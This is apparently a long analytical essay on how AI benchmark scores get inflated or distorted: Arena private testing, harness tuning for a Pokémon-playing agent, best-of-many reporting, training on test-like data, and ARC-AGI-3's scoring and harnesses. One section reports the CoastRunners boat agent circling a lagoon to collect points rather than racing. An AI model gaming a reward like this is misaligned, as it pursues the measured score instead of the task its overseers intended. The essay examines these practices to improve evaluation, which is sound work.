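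A model can score very differently on old and new test problems. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces and 0 out of 10 recent ones. There are also signs that Google's Gemini 3 had been exposed to data from ARC, a puzzle test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of training on close copies. It studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained three versions of a small model on the same amount of data, but with different shares of it from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

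| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, objects that an AI judge graded these answers, so the result does not apply to the live site. MMLU is also quite unlike conversation, and the model may have become better at answering ordinary questions in ways that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure. Still, the higher win rate was not a sign of broader knowledge.

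### Repairing the harness after each failure

In September 2026 a model called Jev finished Pokémon Red in under a week. The programmer Simon Willison explains that Jev reads text as a language model does but returns only numbers, such as a confidence score for each of several categories. In the game, it chose from a list of options that the harness supplied.

Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* describes how much help Jev had. Claude Opus 5 followed the game log and changed Jev's options or their wording when it got stuck, and viewers sent in tips. The developer, Andrew Boyd, published a list of 474 changes to the harness, most of them listed with the failure that prompted them. For example, Jev had walked into a closed entrance 53 times, and had crossed one ladder 124 times in ten minutes. If all the changes came during the run, they averaged about one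 every 20 minutes.

This process is like training, except that the improvements go into the harness instead of the model. Some of them might help with other tasks. For example, Opus cut the text Jev had to read by about two-thirds and replaced numbers with words. When Jev got caught in a loop, the harness began asking for a decision every six seconds instead of about once a second. But a fix for one particular door is useful only in Pokémon Red. Boyd could find out how many of the changes are general by freezing the harness and starting Jev on a different game.

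Tom's Hardware compares Jev's run with that of Claude Opus 4.5, which had still not finished Pokémon Red in January. A buyer who looked only at the results would rank Jev above Claude, although a newer Claude had been rewriting the options Jev chose from. Another developer, Christian Mathiesen, first let Jev choose the buttons directly, and it never left the opening town. In an office, someone would have to list Jev's options and correct the list after each mistake, and by then the mistake might already have cost money.

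### Reporting the best of many attempts

Suppose an agent finishes a game in 10% of its runs. If the developer runs it 27 times, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%. A video of a successful run would look much like one from an agent that succeeds every time. Live streams such as Claude's make it harder to show only the successes, because viewers see the failures too.

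Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Arena let developers keep the scores of unreleased versions private. To see how much testing several versions this way could help a developer, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

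Arena replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error, about 20 points either way. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the best of many scores benefits from that error. Arena estimates the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also rejects a simulated gain of 100 points because the researchers chose the spread between versions.

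On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a fraction

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of the time, and a 38-point lead to 55%. These are small differences in quality, but the leading models are so close together that they can change a model's rank by several places. Both sides in this dispute also have an interest in it. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

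Arena keeps collecting votes after a model comes out, which gradually corrects a lucky score, but a Pokémon run that a company publishes once gets no such correction. Atari researchers faced the same problem when they tested an agent at intervals during training and reported the score of its best version. Machado and colleagues point out that this score can also hide a later collapse. In Centipede, one method did well early in training and then lost most of its skill.

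### Scoring points without playing as intended

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove in circles to hit them. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more than human players on average.

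A better score from such an agent doesn't mean better racing. If testers had ranked agents by points, one that finished the race would have placed below one that never tried to. Measuring how far the boat got around the course would have fixed this problem. Testers of text adventures and NetHack made a similar change when they replaced those games' own points with measures of progress. An agent can also exploit a bug, which Machado and colleagues say is possible in the Atari game Q*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions.

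### Choosing which game to show

A launch announcement usually has room for only one or two games, and the developer chooses them. Suppose an agent's results vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the variation is roughly normal, the agent's best result from five games will be about 12 points above its average, and its best from ten about 15 points above.

Anthropic presented Claude Fable 5's success in Pokémon FireRed, but the same model did much worse in qingze's tests of Pokémon Crystal and an unfamiliar fan-made game. A buyer who sees only the FireRed result can't tell how typical it is, though the gap doesn't mean Anthropic tried several games and hid the failures. A company can also choose which difficulty setting to report, as in Slay the Spire.

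There is no common ranking if every developer reports a different game. Reporting the same game makes one possible and prevents developers from gaining an advantage by choosing which game to report, although the game may still suit some agents better than others.

### What Atari and Procgen taught researchers

Reinforcement learning has the longest record of these problems. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, nearly every Atari game was deterministic. These games started in the same state every time, and the same actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore do well by memorizing a sequence of button presses, without looking at the screen.

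Some of the platform's developers built a program called the Brute to demonstrate this. It recorded every sequence of actions it tried, followed the best one so far, and occasionally tried a random action to find a better sequence. In an early test, it outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions". At each step, with a probability they set at 0.25, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorized sequence changes buttons 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can adjust when an action comes late, but the Brute couldn't.

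| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the original versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN, DeepMind's learning system. With sticky actions, the Brute scored far below DQN in all five games, while DQN's scores barely changed, so the original ranking in those two games was badly misleading. In a comparison in *Dopamine* (2018), sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, a later system, but Rainbow stayed ahead. Both systems had learned to react to the screen, so removing the opportunity to memorize didn't change their order.

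Other remedies had drawbacks. Testers could make the agent wait for a random time before its first move, but the delay has no effect in Freeway, and programs like the Brute still do well after it. Testers could also replace some of the agent's actions with random ones, but in Q*bert a single wrong move can send the player off the edge of a pyramid.

Sticky actions don't stop an agent from memorizing a level's layout. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found a large gap between agents' performance on training levels and on new ones in four games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem on a larger scale with Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates the levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each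 game, for 200 million steps, and tested them on unseen levels.

In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Beyond a certain point, adding levels also improved performance on the training levels, perhaps because skills learned on one level helped with the next. For routine tests, the researchers recommended training on 500 levels, because agents begin to generalize at around that number.

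In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order, and the agent had to complete each one to reach the next. Agents rarely got past the 20th level, but in most games they became competent at the first several. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Pokémon Red is closer to this fixed sequence than to Procgen's random levels, since its map and story are the same every time. An agent trained on it from scratch could improve steadily while learning little about how to explore. A language model knows a great deal before it sees the game, so it may need far fewer levels to learn something general. Cobbe and colleagues also found that larger networks did better on new levels, although their networks were tiny by today's standards.

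### How large the distortion is

The most direct way to measure overfitting is to build a new version of a test and see how far scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for the mathematics test GSM8K. The researchers paid people to write 1,205 new problems, known as GSM1k, meant to match the originals in difficulty. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. They picked the one new problem out of a group of five 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

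Some models, including most of the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the worst-affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of them. The drops were large enough to change the ranking of closely matched models, but the original scores still reflected a lot of real skill.

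A fresh copy can catch memorized answers, but not heavy practice at the same kind of problem. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried to measure the effect of that practice. They took 56 models and modelled accuracy as

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

where C is the amount of computing used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, r is the accuracy of a guess and ε is random noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at the same amount of computing.

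The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, about 100,000 examples for multiple-choice questions and 600,000 for mathematics, and measured θ again. To check the method, they gave this training to some copies of older models and compared them with copies that hadn't received it. Finally, they trained both groups on the same material to see whether the difference would disappear.

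| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU before equal training | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Trained copies over untrained copies | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead almost vanished, which suggests that most of it came from practice at this kind of task. Memorized questions were probably not the main cause. On two other tests, newer models did no better than older ones at completing a sentence, but they took the lead when the researchers rewrote the same items as multiple-choice questions.

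Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider such practice cheating, and a buyer who needs a model to solve arithmetic problems should welcome it. The practice is a problem only when someone uses the score as a proxy for something else, as the buyer with the office move does with a Pokémon score.

Unequal practice also affects rankings. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after giving each model the same training for each benchmark. On average, two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before this training and about 88% after it (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76).

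Testers could apply this method to games by giving every agent the same practice before the test. This would be expensive for a long game, and testers could retrain a private company's model only if the company allowed it. The results would show which model is best after training, but a buyer who plans to use an agent without further training would still need to know how good it is now.

### Evidence that rankings survive

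Image recognition gives a more reassuring picture. Besides ImageNet, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images that researchers had used heavily for tuning. Models lost between 3% and 15% on the new version. The relation between old and new accuracy was close to a straight line on both tests:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%
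- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Both slopes are greater than 1, so the more accurate models lost less accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

Roelofs (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in 120 contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants could see their results on a public ranking during the contest, but a separate test, used only once, decided the winner. Roelofs compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a harder test. Researchers built a set of noisy web images as different from ImageNet as they could make it, then trained the main ImageNet-era designs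 on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

These rankings probably held up better than those of language models for two reasons. Kaggle contestants mostly trained on the same data, while language-model developers each choose their own. They also learned little from the hidden part of the public test, since each entry returned only a score. But anyone who owns a copy of Pokémon Red has the complete test and can practice on it without limit. Public games are therefore more like the cases in which rankings went wrong.

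### Did companies train for the pelican?

For years, Willison has asked new language models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle by writing SVG, a code for images. The test began as a joke, but it became so well known that Google briefly showed a pelican on a bicycle in its main 2025 conference presentation. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argues that a company that trained for the test would get caught, because its model would draw excellent pelicans on bicycles and much worse pictures of other animals on other vehicles. An OpenAI employee has denied that the company trains for this kind of drawing.

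*Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) tested whether AI companies had worked on making their models better at drawing a pelican on a bicycle. Seven models each drew all 48 combinations of eight animals and six vehicles three times, for a total of 1,008 pictures. Another model rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each picture from 1 to 5, and the average was the picture's score. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of 48, which would be surprising if companies had put much effort into it.

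A pelican on a bicycle could also just be hard to draw, so Castillo used a regression to adjust for the difficulty of each combination, then tested whether any company did unusually well with pelicans, bicycles or the two together, compared with the average company. The differences for pelicans ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points. Only one of the 21 results was statistically significant, a 0.27-point advantage for Gemini 3.5 Flash with bicycles, and about one significant result would be expected by chance.

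This is good evidence against a large, obvious effort by one company, but it doesn't rule out other efforts. The margins of error averaged about 0.6 points, so a smaller boost could have gone undetected. A company that trained on drawings of all kinds would have improved at every combination. If all seven companies had trained equally on pelicans, their shared advantage would have been included in the regression's estimate of the pelican's difficulty. Only the low overall ranking is evidence against this last possibility.

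A similar test for Pokémon could use FireRed and two other Pokémon games that have just as many guides but that no company has featured in a launch. Testers would also rearrange the map of each game, as qingze proposed for FireRed. Every agent would play all six with the same simple harness, which nobody could change during the test. For each agent, the testers would calculate

D = (FireRed score − its average on the other two original games) − (the same difference for the average agent).

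An agent with a clearly positive D would be suspiciously good at FireRed. If its advantage disappeared on the rearranged map, it had probably memorized the original one. If agents did better on all three original maps than on the rearranged ones, web guides would be a more likely explanation than special training. To check whether every company had trained on FireRed, the testers could also estimate how hard each game is from the results of people who had never played Pokémon.

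Castillo's experiment cost about $80. The Pokémon version would need 126 runs, with seven agents, six games and three runs per agent on each game. Taking Fable 5 through the opening section of FireRed cost qingze roughly $70, and at that price the 126 runs would cost nearly $9,000. Three runs per game would also be enough to detect only large effects, because one agent's time can vary so much from run to run.

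### Which routes change the ranking

If an agent's score is its ability A plus a boost B from optimisation, agent 2 will overtake a more capable agent 1 when

B₂ − B₁ > A₁ − A₂.

Boosting every agent's score by the same amount inflates the scores but doesn't change the ranking. Small differences in the boost can change the ranking only among agents whose scores were already close.

| Route | Mainly inflates scores when | Also spoils the ranking when |
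|---|---|---|
| Training on the game | Every developer trains on it to a similar extent | Some train on it much more than others |
| Repairing the harness | All agents use the same finished harness and benefit equally | Each agent has its own harness, or one agent gets most of the repairs |
| Reporting the best attempt | Everyone makes the same number of attempts and the results vary equally | Agents are closely matched, or an unreliable agent gets many more attempts |
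| Scoring in unintended ways | All agents find the same trick and gain equally from it | Only some agents find it |
| Choosing the game | The choice suits all agents equally | Each developer shows a different game |

Unintended scoring can distort results the most, because the boost can be very large and may have nothing to do with ability. Repeated attempts usually matter less when the score is an average over thousands of votes, but they can turn a "did not finish" into a "finished". Training and harness repairs fall in between, and language model developers rarely apply either equally.

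Testers can address several of these problems by choosing the game themselves, setting the harness in advance and publishing every run. Unequal training is harder to address, because a buyer usually can't find out what a company trained its model on.

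## ARC-AGI-3 and other games designed to resist optimisation

Even if nobody can find out what a company trained its model on, testers can write games that the company has never seen. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, is an attempt to do this with 135 small puzzle games, most of them secret. None of the games comes with instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The best models scored below 1% when the test came out and 100% by November.

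### Why the first two ARC tests wore out

ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, and follows his 2019 argument for measuring how efficiently a system learns. The first two ARC tests used still puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the player applies that rule to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2 (2025). The scored puzzles were private and differed from one another, so a system couldn't memorize the answers.

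ARC-AGI-1 remained useful as a benchmark for about five years. The winner of its first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives 24% as the top score in the benchmark's first contest, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner a year later scored 91.25%.

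*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the new games, attributes part of this to mass practice. A developer can have a model write and solve new ARC-style puzzles, check the answers with a program, train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, hardly anything in the private set is really new to the model, although it has never seen those particular puzzles. The foundation believes something like this happened with both tests, whether or not the companies intended it.

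Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. ARC's files store each color as a number, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the meaning of the numbers. Gemini still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching ARC's code. The model had evidently seen ARC data. Knowing the code is much weaker evidence that it was trained on millions of imitations, because the public puzzles had been online since 2019 and it could have learned the code from ordinary web pages.

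### Hidden games that differ from the public ones

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nothing on the board changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

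The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the rest of the set. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Beyond the introductory levels, they wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

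Only 25 of the games are public, as a demonstration. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it has to send to the companies' servers, and keeps another 55 fully private for its annual contest. In ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. The hidden games also use a wider range of mechanics than the public ones, with little overlap between the two. Procgen's training and test levels, by contrast, came from the same generator.

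The semi-private games could still leak, so ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep the data and plans to release a new version of the test about once a year. It also compares each model's public and semi-private scores, since a change in the gap could be a sign of overfitting.

That check works only if testers know which set is harder, and the foundation's documents contradict each other on this. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, while the testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. That gap is consistent with the paper's description, but practice on the public games could also explain it.

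### How the scoring works

ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing a, the number of actions the agent took, with h, a human baseline:

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 10, it scores 100%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%, and if it takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. A level it doesn't complete scores zero. Only actions in the game count, so the agent can think for as long as it likes. (The formula printed in the paper squares the ratio after applying the limit, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and the current rules both set the maximum at 115%.)

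An official run would rarely score as low as 1% on a completed level, because the testers save money by stopping an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the median human. Completing the level at that point is worth about 4%.

The 115% limit effectively keeps a rare but enormous scoring error from dominating the result. Without it, an agent that used a bug to complete a level in two actions, against a baseline of 20, would score (20/2)², or 10,000%, on that level.

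Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the game score is

E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

The first term in the brackets prevents very efficient play on early levels from making up for later levels that the agent never finished. An agent that completes four levels out of five can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%. The final result is the average over all games. Here is an invented game with six levels:

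| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution to game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 4% | 1/21 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2/21 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3/21 | 14.3% |
| 4 | 40 | 32 | 115% | 4/21 | 21.9% |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 25% | 5/21 | 6.0% |
| 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0% | 6/21 | 0% |
| Total | | | | | 44.7% |

The agent completed five of the six levels and matched or beat the human baseline on two of them, but scored below 50%. An agent that completed every level of every game with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%. A buyer therefore can't tell from the score whether an agent got stuck or finished slowly.

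### What the human baseline means

The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game once, without instructions. A game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the testers rank the people who completed it by number of actions and use the upper median, which is third place out of four or five.

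ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) announced a scoring change on April 14. Before then, the baseline was the second-best player's action count, and the maximum score for a level was 100%. Suppose five people completed a level in 8, 9, 12, 15 and 30 actions. The old baseline would be 9 and the new one 12, so an agent that took 18 actions would have scored 25% before the change and 44% after. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline rewarded luck, because in at least one level an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution. Overall, the change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

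The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each one. In the public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 recorded attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. A forum user who read the paper, momom2, objects that the baseline for each level includes only people who succeeded. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so an agent that scores 100% does considerably better than the average person tested.

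### Two kinds of overfitting

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes two ways to prepare an agent for the test. One is task-specific overfitting, in which developers use knowledge of particular games, in training or in the harness, and then report results on the same games. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves. Because developers can overfit to public games, the foundation never counts them towards an official score.

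In domain-specific overfitting, developers prepare an agent for games like those in ARC-AGI-3, for instance by training it on thousands of imitations or by putting strategies for ARC-AGI-3 in the harness. Such an agent might do well on hidden games but be no better at anything else. Keeping the games secret can stop developers from overfitting an agent to the specific games in the test, but it only makes domain-specific overfitting harder.

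The foundation tested how well specially built harnesses work on new games. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of a game called TR87 from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

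The foundation concluded that the model could read the boards well enough to play, which follows from the result in TR87. It also concluded that gains from a specially built harness don't carry over to unfamiliar games. But TR87, like BP35, wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness had helped with at least one new game. BP35 was also unusually difficult for people. Only 2 of 14 finished it, while 6 of 12 finished TR87, so the model may have failed at BP35 because the game is hard rather than because the harness was too specialized.

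### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.5%. Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that these slightly newer models often saw what an action did without working out the general rule, mistook the game for one they knew from training, or completed a level without learning from it. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the best score was still only 1.5% on June 30.

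In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then investigated its model's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some short notes. When that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

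Chollet accepted settings like these. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes his distinction between harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", which the official test forbids, and general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

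Since September, ARC Prize has used two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses. The "provider adapter" uses a company's own features for keeping reasoning and summarizing long histories. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 with the standard harness and 99.9% for $18,817 with the adapter. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

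Most of the highest official scores in the table below come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard scores of the last two models come from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletters *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both November 2026).

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
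| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes the order of the last two models. Fable 5.2 leads by about 9 points with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about 2 when comparing each model's best official result. A buyer who wants an agent for the office move should probably give more weight to the second comparison, because a company would normally use the features that keep an agent's reasoning. But both models score so close to the maximum in that comparison that the buyer can learn very little from the difference.

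ARC-AGI-3 still distinguishes between less capable models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the harnesses, but the games evidently require something that the static puzzles don't.

Outside developers have reported very high scores too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* mentions that Opus 5 cleared every level of the public games using a harness from the chip company NVIDIA. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* credits its score to a general-purpose harness that programmers already use for other work. A general harness is more relevant to office work than one with puzzle strategies built in. But a high score on the public games is weak evidence of ability however an agent gets it, since a replay program can also score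 100%.

### What caused the rise

The harness explains part of Astra's high score. According to TNW, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning setting turned off, 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses.

With the standard harness for both, the score rose 55 points in two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%. A better harness can't account for that rise, but the scoring formula may exaggerate it. An agent that completes every level and halves its actions, from three times the baseline number to one and a half times, quadruples its score from 11% to 44%. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden leap, although early models also failed to complete most levels at any speed.

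Training on imitations of the games could explain much of the rest. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the format became public. Anthropic has not explained the model's gain. The best outside evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it was statistically tied with Fable 5, which it clearly beat on ARC-AGI-3.

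In one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says one would expect this pattern from training on that type of game. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one bad result could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

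ARC Prize's contest shows that developers can prepare for the hidden games. In the summer of 2025, a team from Tufa Labs won a preview contest with 12.58%, using a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. In December 2026, Faisal reports, Tufa Labs won the full contest with 72.56%. The winning programs can run offline, so they don't depend on a company's commercial model. A specially built system can score about as high on hidden games as the leading commercial models do with the standard harness, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the contest uses different games and conditions.

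There is also evidence of general progress. ARC Prize saw Astra turn unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules and invent its own shorthand for planning moves. That approach looks useful for any new problem, although Astra could have learned it from training on similar games. Results on other tests are more informative. Leading models since Astra have beaten the median human player at Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game that has little in common with ARC-AGI-3's colored grids. But their work for Epoch AI in November still fell short of what Epoch expects from an employee.

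All three causes probably contributed. The harness can't explain the rise among models that used the same one, and training on imitations can't easily explain better play in an unrelated board game. It is not known how much of Astra's or Fable 5.2's score comes from such training. ARC Prize itself does not consider the result proof of general intelligence, partly because the games are bounded and deterministic (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

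Three experiments would help separate the causes of the rise. The table gives the result to expect if each cause were the main one.

| Experiment | General progress | Training on imitations | Better harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run old and new models in the same harness | New models do much better | New models do much better | Scores are similar |
| Keep the rules of the hidden games but change how they look and how the player controls them | Scores stay about the same | Scores fall | Scores stay about the same |
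| Train an older model on thousands of imitations | Score rises a little | Score rises a lot | Score rises a little |

ARC Prize has already done most of the first experiment. Testing older models such as Sol on the semi-private games with an adapter would make it more complete, because it would show how close they could get to Astra's 99.9% with the same help.

For the second experiment, testers could replace the square grid with a written description or a board of hexagons. They would also have to test people on the new versions, because changing a game's appearance can make it harder. If Astra's score fell but people's did not, the model had probably learned the format. The third experiment resembles the equal practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave to older language models. It needs a model that finished training before March 2026. If practice on imitations brought that model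 close to 70% on hidden games, a score at that level would be poor evidence of general progress. Companies could also disclose whether they had trained on such games.

### Other ways to protect a game

ARC-AGI-3's protection was expensive. A game studio had to design and program the games, and the foundation then tested 414 candidates on 486 people to arrive at 135. At about $130 per person, the testers' basic pay alone would have come to roughly $63,000. Even so, the leading models reached the top of the scale in only about six months. Other designs cost less or protect against different problems, which the four forms of Goodhart's law help to distinguish.

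Some benchmarks, such as GVGAI-LLM, can generate new games. GVGAI-LLM describes its arcade games in a short formal language, so testers can produce new games and levels quickly. Testing agents on many games is a good remedy for regressional Goodhart. In the earlier example with 25 versions of an agent, the winner's score overstated its ability by a factor of two. If each version played 16 different games and its luck in each was independent, the overstatement would fall to about 6%. New levels also make memorized solutions useless. But developers can practice with the generator too, and testers who want human scores for comparison have to recruit people again for every new game.

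Learn2Play Bench reshuffles games. In Pokémon, testers could rearrange the map, as qingze proposed, or change which attacks work against which opponents. This counters a causal form of Goodhart, in which training raises the score without improving the agent's ability to explore. Reshuffling takes little work because testers don't need a new game, but they do have to check that the altered version can still be finished and is about as hard as before. A developer could respond by training on many reshuffled copies, which might teach the agent to explore or might only teach it to expect that kind of change.

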